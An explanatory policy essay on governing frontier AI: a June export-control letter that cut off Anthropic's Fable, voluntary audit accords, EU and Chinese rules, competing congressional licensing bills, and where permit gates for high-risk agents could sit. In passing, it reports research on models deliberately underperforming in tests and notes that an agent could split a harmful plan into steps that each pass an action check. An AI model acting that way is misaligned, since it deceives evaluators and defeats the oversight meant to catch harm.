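American export law lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in a private "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Bloomberg published the one Anthropic received on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

The letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users from specified countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered nearly everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful US resident, and it did not explain how the models served military intelligence. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law fits the government's concern more closely, but the government still has to show that someone exported something.

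When a student in Paris asks Fable a question, the model's files stay on a server and only an answer reaches France. For foreign nationals inside the United States, the department has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as sending it to that person's home country. The dispute is over whether answering questions "releases" the model.

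Past practice suggests that these rules do not cover the use of Fable. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside them, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if that access reveals nothing about the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

The government could argue that a user can extract a model's abilities without seeing its files. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. In response, Harvard Law Review compares distillation to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the deemed-export rule does not cover the finished program. If the chance of reconstructing the code doesn't make a program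 a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make every chatbot conversation one.

The distillation argument is stronger against a laboratory that sends millions of queries than against a student who sends ten. It might justify limiting bulk use by named companies, but it does little to justify a ban on all foreigners. The order has its strongest justification when applied to foreign employees who work with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably is a release.

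The department had no rule that fit better. In May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items. The Treasury's sanctions powers can cover cloud services, but the law behind them exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. Professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested treating individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a controlled item, but the June letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

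The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. A week later the government withdrew the controls, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. Without a ruling, Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer, which would also have to choose between complying at once and risking penalties while it contested the letter.

### Why the effect on users is hard to measure

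Some of Fable's users may have moved to other developers during the shutdown, but traffic figures could easily mislead anyone trying to count them. Programmers can use many companies' models with one account through a service called a gateway. Suppose that on one gateway Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20% to 17% while Fable was offline, and a Chinese developer's share rose from zero to 7%. Those changes would not by themselves show that an American security order had sent American customers to a Chinese model.

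Figures like these could not establish that. If the Chinese developer had launched a new model in the same week, programmers might have tried it even with no competitor offline. The Chinese developer would also have gained seven points while Anthropic lost only three, so at least four must have come from developers that the order did not affect.

The order's effect could also be larger than the fall in Anthropic's share, because customers who moved from Fable to one of the company's older models would leave its total share unchanged. Fable had been available for only three days, so there was hardly any normal period to compare with.

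A gateway's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes changing models easy, while a bank that has built its software around one developer may take months to switch. The gateway's data would also leave out anyone who uses Claude through Anthropic's own website or a large cloud provider.

Daily usage figures for each model, from several gateways and from Anthropic's own service, would be much more useful because researchers could check whether customers who had used Fable in its first three days moved to rival models more often than similar customers who had not. Anthropic's account of the episode includes no usage figures. Without such data, researchers cannot tell whether the order led many customers to switch to rivals or almost none.

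### From a private framework to hired auditors

By September, pressure for stricter control had grown. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders, citing incidents that summer involving groups of AI agents. They argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose, and asked for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

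The White House instead chose to cooperate with AI companies. On 29 September it announced a second executive order and an agreement with the industry, and the vice president praised cooperation over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the agreement, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

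The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, carries out the agreement. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it began work in October on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also allow the industry to create a self-regulatory organisation to set safety and security standards.

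American finance has long used self-regulatory bodies. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers, can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious penalty because federal law requires most brokers to belong. Without a similar law for AI, a developer expelled from an industry body could keep releasing models. The largest companies might also write standards that suit themselves and burden smaller competitors.

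The September agreement had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance.

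These are promises about how a company organises itself. None requires a developer to delay a release, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on 31 December could still be reading documents when the company's next model goes on sale. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hesitate to report something that would prevent a launch.

### Europe and China

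The European Union lets developers release general-purpose models without approval. Since August 2025, however, the AI Act has required them to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of certain free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

Developers of models that could cause harm on a very large scale have further duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this group. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of open models in this group are not exempt.

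In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. This power applies after release, somewhat like the one the Commerce Department used in June, but it comes with published duties and a procedure. The power couldn't help European customers who lost Fable because of an American decision.

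The Act's high-risk rules cover medical devices and uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. In most fields other than medical devices, developers may assess their own systems instead of going to a notified body. The agreement that delayed the rules for medical devices also postponed the rules for these other fields, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For now, a company can sell a new recruitment system in Europe without meeting the high-risk rules, although discrimination and privacy law still apply.

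China requires something close to permission before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and file details of its service with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials have applied this requirement broadly to public chatbots. Although the procedure is formally a filing, companies are expected to wait until officials have accepted it before launching. By the end of March 2025, the authorities had accepted filings for 346 services.

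The technical standard behind the filing sets numerical targets, whereas the American review has never published any. A developer must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, then test the model on a random sample of at least 300. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sample, so it could answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. To discourage developers from making a chatbot refuse everything, the standard also limits refusals of acceptable questions to 5%.

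These tests measure different things from the American ones. Political content is at the top of the list, which also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. A model that avoids forbidden subjects may still be very good at breaking into computers. The filing rule exempts systems that companies develop or use without offering them to the public in China, and it does not clearly stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights for the rest of the world.

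In Europe, Anthropic could launch Fable after meeting its duties, and the Commission could object afterwards. In China, the company would have needed an accepted filing before opening the service to the public. In the United States, Anthropic launched Fable with no formal permission and lost access to the market three days later.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

Congress has not passed a law on the release of advanced models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the bills had reached a vote by the full House. The proposals have since become much stricter.

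Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would require large developers to publish safety information, report incidents and pay for independent audits, with heavier duties for larger companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In a press release, Obernolte's office describes the bill as a single national standard and says coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research.

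Under the July bill summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's activities in an emergency that threatened imminent catastrophe. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could therefore cost $365 million, which a very large company might accept for an early release, so the emergency power is the stronger restraint. Congressional auditors would also report every year on whether the organisations that check AI developers are independent of the industry.

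On the same day, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a narrower bill. It would require developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could not stop copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

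Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version would no longer override stronger state laws. The bill would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act goes further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and a full discussion draft followed in early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, describes compulsory safety plans and incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency power to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy, a Utah Republican, emphasised that states could keep their own safeguards. According to Hashim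 and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. In early September, Gold (2026) expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill as soon as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Days later, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the senators' draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block certain unsafe models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft's text was not public at that point. Hashim and colleagues did not count it among the three serious bills before Congress in December.

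The third of those bills is the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. The details in the comparison below come from Hashim and colleagues, except those of the Senate draft, which come from Stan.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required first | Remain |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government could block a dangerous model | Remain |
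| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators | Federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release | Remain |
| Senate draft, September | Still in dispute | Government could block certain models | Overridden |

The difference between requiring approval and being able to block a release matters most when the regulator is slow. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would have to wait for the regulator's decision before releasing a model. If the regulator instead had a power to block, a company could generally release a model unless officials stopped it, so a short-staffed agency might let a dangerous one through. The SAFE AI Act falls between the two, because a model would need government testing before use, but the final decision would be whether to block it.

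Hashim and colleagues consider the MONITOR Act in effect a formal version of the Trump administration's current practice. The order against Anthropic and the request to OpenAI support that view, but two cases do not show that every developer now waits for approval. Unlike current practice, formal licensing would have to come with criteria and a decision that companies could contest, which would help them.

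Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with AI systems that speed up the development of their successors. The draft would require tests both before a developer uses a new model internally, which needs no permission today, and before public release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models become more capable and could require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

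Enforcing such a limit would be hard. Capability has no agreed unit, and a developer might not know how much better a model will be before training it. Computing power is easier to measure, and the draft also allows limits on that, but better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computers. Evaluators working inside the company would be more likely to notice such an improvement than officials who read its reports.

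Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. In the meantime, the government could stop a release but would not yet have the new standards or embedded evaluators to help it decide when to do so. Any of these proposals that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again as a new bill.

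## Whether permits could govern high-risk AI agents

Most of the bills before Congress concern the release of a model, but much of the harm an AI agent can do depends on what people connect it to. An agent that can book a flight with a traveller's credit card could empty a pension fund with a trustee's password. The potential harm is growing. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that current models can break into a hardened simulated company network without human help.

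The case for requiring a permit before anyone deploys a high-risk agent rests on six claims:

1. The law can define the risky use.
2. Tests before deployment predict how the agent will behave in use.
3. Officials can identify someone and make them comply.
4. People without a permit cannot easily get a close substitute.
5. The authority is competent, and the companies it regulates cannot bend it to their interests.
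6. The permit prevents more harm than the delay causes.

These claims are more plausible for some agents than for others. Four hypothetical agents illustrate the differences: one books travel, one moves a client's money, one renews prescriptions and one searches computer networks for weaknesses.

### Defining the risky use

A law that requires permits for "high-risk agents" has to define them. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring a system's agency separately from its intelligence, along three dimensions: how rigidly it keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking anyone, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks. Small programs called probes would measure each dimension from the model's internal activity, and engineers could then increase or reduce it. Regulators could set different limits for different industries,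 and a ceiling that no agent may exceed.

Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the approach. Even a good measure of agency would be a poor measure of danger. An agent that tries forty airlines before it finds a seat is independent and persistent but harmless. An agent that transfers a client's life savings on a single command can do serious harm, though it may score low on both traits.

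Legislators can avoid this problem by defining acts instead of agents. The law already defines prescribing a medicine and managing a client's money, and those definitions do not depend on how the software reached its decision. Risky use is harder to define for an agent that searches networks. Breaking into a bank's network to find its weaknesses is a crime unless the bank has asked for it, but the software does the same thing in both cases. A permit for that agent would have to be limited to named networks, and someone would have to check that each owner had agreed.

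### What tests can predict

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks agents by their time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. It also concluded that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

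One difficulty is cost, because evaluators have to pay skilled people to attempt each new task first. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year, and tasks ten times as long would need about 32,000 hours of human work.

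The figures are also imprecise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. Officials can therefore rely on these figures to see that agents are improving quickly, but not to decide whether an agent is above or below a legal limit of 24 hours.

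A permit also depends on how rarely an agent makes serious mistakes, which time horizons do not measure. They describe what an agent can do half the time, but a bank needs to know how rarely the agent will send money to the wrong account. Good results in coding are also weak evidence of good judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent might therefore write excellent software and still fail to notice that a client's odd instruction came from a fraudster. Boddy and Joseph also cite research in which models deliberately underperformed in tests, so a low score for a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

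Testing is more informative when it covers one job under known rules. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, built software that turns an industry's regulations into test cases, such as cash payments just above and just below the $10,000 threshold at which American banks must file a report. But their method covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements they checked it against, and its lead over asking a model to write the tests was not statistically significant.

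Tuan and Sanyal also describe an agent that checked new customers for a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, so its decisions did not take effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a badly configured rule had stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. Testing the underlying model would not have revealed this fault. The bank, not the software's supplier, would have been liable for the missed matches.

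AI agents are easier to test than cars and medicines in one respect, because they can work through thousands of simulated cases overnight. If an agent made 30,000 simulated transfers without an error, the rule of three would suggest an error rate below one in 10,000. That figure applies to real transfers only if the simulated clients and fraudsters behave like real ones.

### Finding someone to hold responsible

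*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing technical standards can establish which agent made a request and whether it had access, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to a person or company. Software would check the agent's legal terms before the agent acted, and the responsible person could cancel its authority.

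Criminals would not register their agents, and many honest firms might fail to apply for permits because they do not know about all the agents their staff use. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations already have staff using agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, though they cite no survey for this.

Large developers are much easier to find. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state accused OpenAI of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. California did not need a licensing law to bring the case, which supports relying on liability when the defendant is known and can pay.

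An authority could also try to control the computers that agents run on. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a scheme in which people affected by an agent contribute a special currency for or against its continued operation. If there is enough support, the agent's chips receive a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. Chandra and colleagues exclude agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, because they think a fixed safety limit should override popular support for those agents. The scheme therefore leaves out some of the agents for which a permit matters most.

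When an agent needs a bank or pharmacy to accept its request, officials can regulate the bank or pharmacy instead of looking for the agent's operator.

### Substitutes that anyone can download

Refusing a permit achieves little if the applicant can download a model that is nearly as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier leading models lagged by similar amounts when their weights were released, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*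 reports a similar estimate from Mozilla.

If the United States alone refused to let a company release a model that was unusually good at breaking into networks, attackers could, by Raschka's figures, download an equivalent about three months after the planned release date. The delay might be longer, because imitators can train on a closed model's answers only after its developer makes it available. Defenders would also gain time if officials saw models earlier, since laboratories may reach this level of capability privately before releasing a model.

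The gap in one skill can differ from the gap in general ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights. The Next Web reported that its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor scored 33%. Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try to train the skill back in.

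A free model can still be hard to run. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as having roughly three trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary laptop has. Most individuals would therefore have to rent the model from a hosting company, and an authority could require these companies to check their customers. That would make misuse harder for a lone criminal, but a well-funded group could buy its own machines.

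### Whether officials can judge the evidence

With Anthropic's cooperation, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative because, the company said, it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted material, but readers cannot check how METR reached those conclusions.

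Congress could give an authority the right to see such evidence in confidence, as the FDA sees manufacturers' trade secrets. The evidence would still be hard to interpret. METR reports that much of what it saw had several plausible explanations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about them. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice if officials were too lenient with a company.

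The risk of regulatory capture is greatest when one authority decides whether to permit every advanced model. A few developers employ many of the people who understand the newest systems, so the authority would probably recruit from those companies and lose staff to them. Banking supervisors and pharmacy boards face similar pressures, but they deal with more familiar harms, and a weak pharmacy board in one state does not set the rules for other states.

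### The constitutional objection

An American developer denied a licence could argue that publishing a model is speech, which the First Amendment protects from government restriction. Courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens.

Mark and Scher expect a well-designed licensing law to survive a free-speech challenge. They think courts would probably protect training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them, but probably not a model's weights, which instruct a machine and don't communicate a message to anyone. A chatbot's answers are more likely to count as speech, but as the user's speech.

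Mark and Scher's main precedent is a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. The government required its author, Daniel Bernstein, to get an arms-export licence before publishing it. Federal courts sided with Bernstein because researchers use source code to explain ideas to one another. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the form of a program that only a computer reads. The comparison is reasonable, but the courts did not have to rule on object code in Bernstein's case, and the case does not bind courts today.

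If a court treated a model's release as speech, the licensing scheme might need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify any refusal. That last duty is awkward for a permit scheme, because officials might have to show that a model was dangerous instead of the developer having to show that it was safe. The tests they would have to use are expensive, inexact and easy to dispute.

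Courts are more lenient towards rules that do not depend on the content of speech. For example, they have upheld restrictions on software that defeats copy protection because those restrictions target what the software does. A limit on a model's ability to break into computers could be treated the same way. But a rule against explaining how to make a biological weapon concerns content, so the government would need a compelling reason for it and would have to draft it narrowly.

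Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) as evidence that courts may accept such a reason. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that any of them was about to attack. But the organisation wanted to work directly with known terrorist groups, whereas a developer who publishes weights offers them to everybody.

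A ban on publication can quickly become pointless. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. A dispute over a model's licence could end the same way if another developer released an equivalent model before it was resolved.

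Mark and Scher see administrative law as the larger obstacle to licensing. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, because courts are reluctant to read such a broad power into an old one, and ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. These problems mostly affect licences for models. They matter less for conduct such as transferring money or dispensing tablets, because the law already regulates the banks and pharmacies that do it.

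### When a check is worth its cost

A six-month review makes little sense for an agent whose mistakes are small and easy to reverse. A check on each act takes much less time, and is worth having if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that an act is harmful, d is the share of harmful acts the check catches, L is the average loss and c is the cost of each check, including delay.

In an example with invented figures, a check costs 10 cents and catches 80% of both harmful bank transfers and wrong travel bookings. If one transfer in 10,000 is harmful and the average loss is $5,000, the check saves 0.0001 × 0.8 × $5,000, or 40 cents per transfer, so it is worthwhile. If one booking in 1,000 is wrong, at an average cost of $100, it saves only 8 cents per booking, which is less than the check costs.

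This calculation suits frequent, limited losses. For a disaster that has never happened, p is a guess and L has no obvious ceiling. Some supporters of permits argue that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies a delay, but the delay may deprive defenders of a tool for repairing their networks. When an open-weight equivalent is likely to arrive in about three months, there is a reasonable case for holding a dangerous model back briefly while defenders use it, but a much weaker one for holding it back for a year.

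### Three places for the gate

If permits were required at release, a developer would submit its finished model to officials, who would test it for dangerous abilities and try to defeat its safeguards. They could approve the model, limit it to certain customers or refuse it. The developer would resubmit any substantially changed version. A single decision would cover every later user, which is efficient when the model itself is the danger. But officials could not foresee every account, tool and instruction that users might add. They would also miss models released abroad and, unless the law covered them, models that a developer used only for its own work.

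A pre-deployment check by the company operating an agent would begin with a description of the agent's job. In Tuan and Sanyal's version, the company specifies what the agent may do, which subjects it may handle, which rules it must never break, which regulations apply and how independently it works. In their example, a bank's compliance agent may report suspicious transactions but not approve loans. At the lowest level of independence, a person approves every action. At the highest, the agent acts alone and reports afterwards, so it must pass more tests with a higher pass mark.

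The outcome is approval, conditional approval or rejection of one version of the agent. Saparning would issue a digital certificate with an expiry date and a public record of whether the authority had revoked it. A hospital or insurer could check whether the permission was still valid. The process would not cover companies and individuals that never apply, including employees who connect an agent to their employer's systems without telling anyone. A company could also pass tests that omit half of the relevant rules.

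A gate at the consequential act leaves the agent free to plan but gives it no power to complete certain acts alone. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, explains how this could work for a prescription:

1. The agent tells a central service that it wants to prescribe a drug. The service issues a unique number for the request and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent collects signed statements from the patient-records system, a drug-interaction checker and a service that verifies the prescriber's licence. Each statement includes the number and an expiry time.
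3. The service checks the signatures, the number and the times, and makes sure that no statement is missing.
4. It applies a fixed rule and refuses the request unless the rule permits it.
5. It records the decision in a log that reveals any later tampering.

The agent cannot forge a statement because it does not have the signing keys, and it cannot reuse an old statement because the number would be wrong. But the service could accept a false statement if someone had stolen a signing key. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that an agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each pass the check. Acts that are not on the list are not checked at all.

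The prescribing example has another gap. The rule checks for drug interactions, a valid licence and an adult patient, but does not check whether the patient has the illness that the drug treats. An agent could therefore pass every check and still obtain the wrong medicine. So far the design exists as demonstration software, with no results from a working pharmacy or bank.

### Four agents at three gates

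The table gives the likely result for each agent if a competent authority runs the gate.

| Agent | Gate at release | Gate at the operating company | Gate at the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books travel | Does nothing | Displaces use | Holds, through ordinary card checks |
| Moves a client's money | Does nothing | Holds for firms, displaces some private use | Holds at banks that can recognise an agent |
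| Renews prescriptions | Does nothing | Holds for companies, displaces some patients to chatbots | Holds at pharmacies |
| Searches networks for weaknesses | Holds for about three months, then displaces use | Holds for security firms, does nothing about criminals | Does nothing |

A review that screens new models for dangerous abilities would not affect an AI travel agent, because booking a hotel requires none. Even if officials blocked the newest model, an older one could make the same booking. If every company that offered a booking agent needed a permit, many customers would instead use a general-purpose agent on their own computers. It would be better to check payments, as card issuers already do, because a spending limit applies whichever agent uses the card.

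The main dangers of an agent that moves a client's money come from its access to accounts and from fraudulent instructions, and a review of the model would mostly miss them. An operating permit would restrain an investment firm because the firm has a business to lose. But clients could give their passwords to their own agents, and the agent's login would look to the bank like the client's.

To stop this, banks would have to give agents separate credentials, with limits on how much they can send and to whom. Banks would also have to add up related transfers, or an agent could get around a $10,000 limit with fifty payments of $1,000. If the limits were too tight, some clients would go back to sharing passwords. Others might move their savings into cryptocurrency that they hold themselves, so no bank could refuse a transfer.

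An operating permit could require evidence that a prescription agent asks about an overdue blood test, which a review at release would not show. A stricter version of Utah's pilot might do this. A pharmacy could also refuse requests from agents whose operators had never applied for a permit. The two checks work well together because testing the operator's service can reveal poor clinical judgement that the pharmacy's check would miss. Neither would help a patient who stopped taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice, since nobody has to approve that decision.

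An agent that finds a security weakness in a network can get in without valid authority, so the computer under attack cannot be relied on to refuse it the way a bank or pharmacist could refuse an agent without acceptable credentials. An operating permit would work for security firms, whose customers want proof that a tester is legitimate, but criminals would not apply for one.

Controls on a model's release would restrict criminals too, at least until they could download an equivalent model. In the meantime, the developer could keep the model on its own servers and offer it only to testers who proved they had the network owner's consent. By Raschka's figures, owners would have about three months to find and fix weaknesses in their networks before attackers had a comparable tool.
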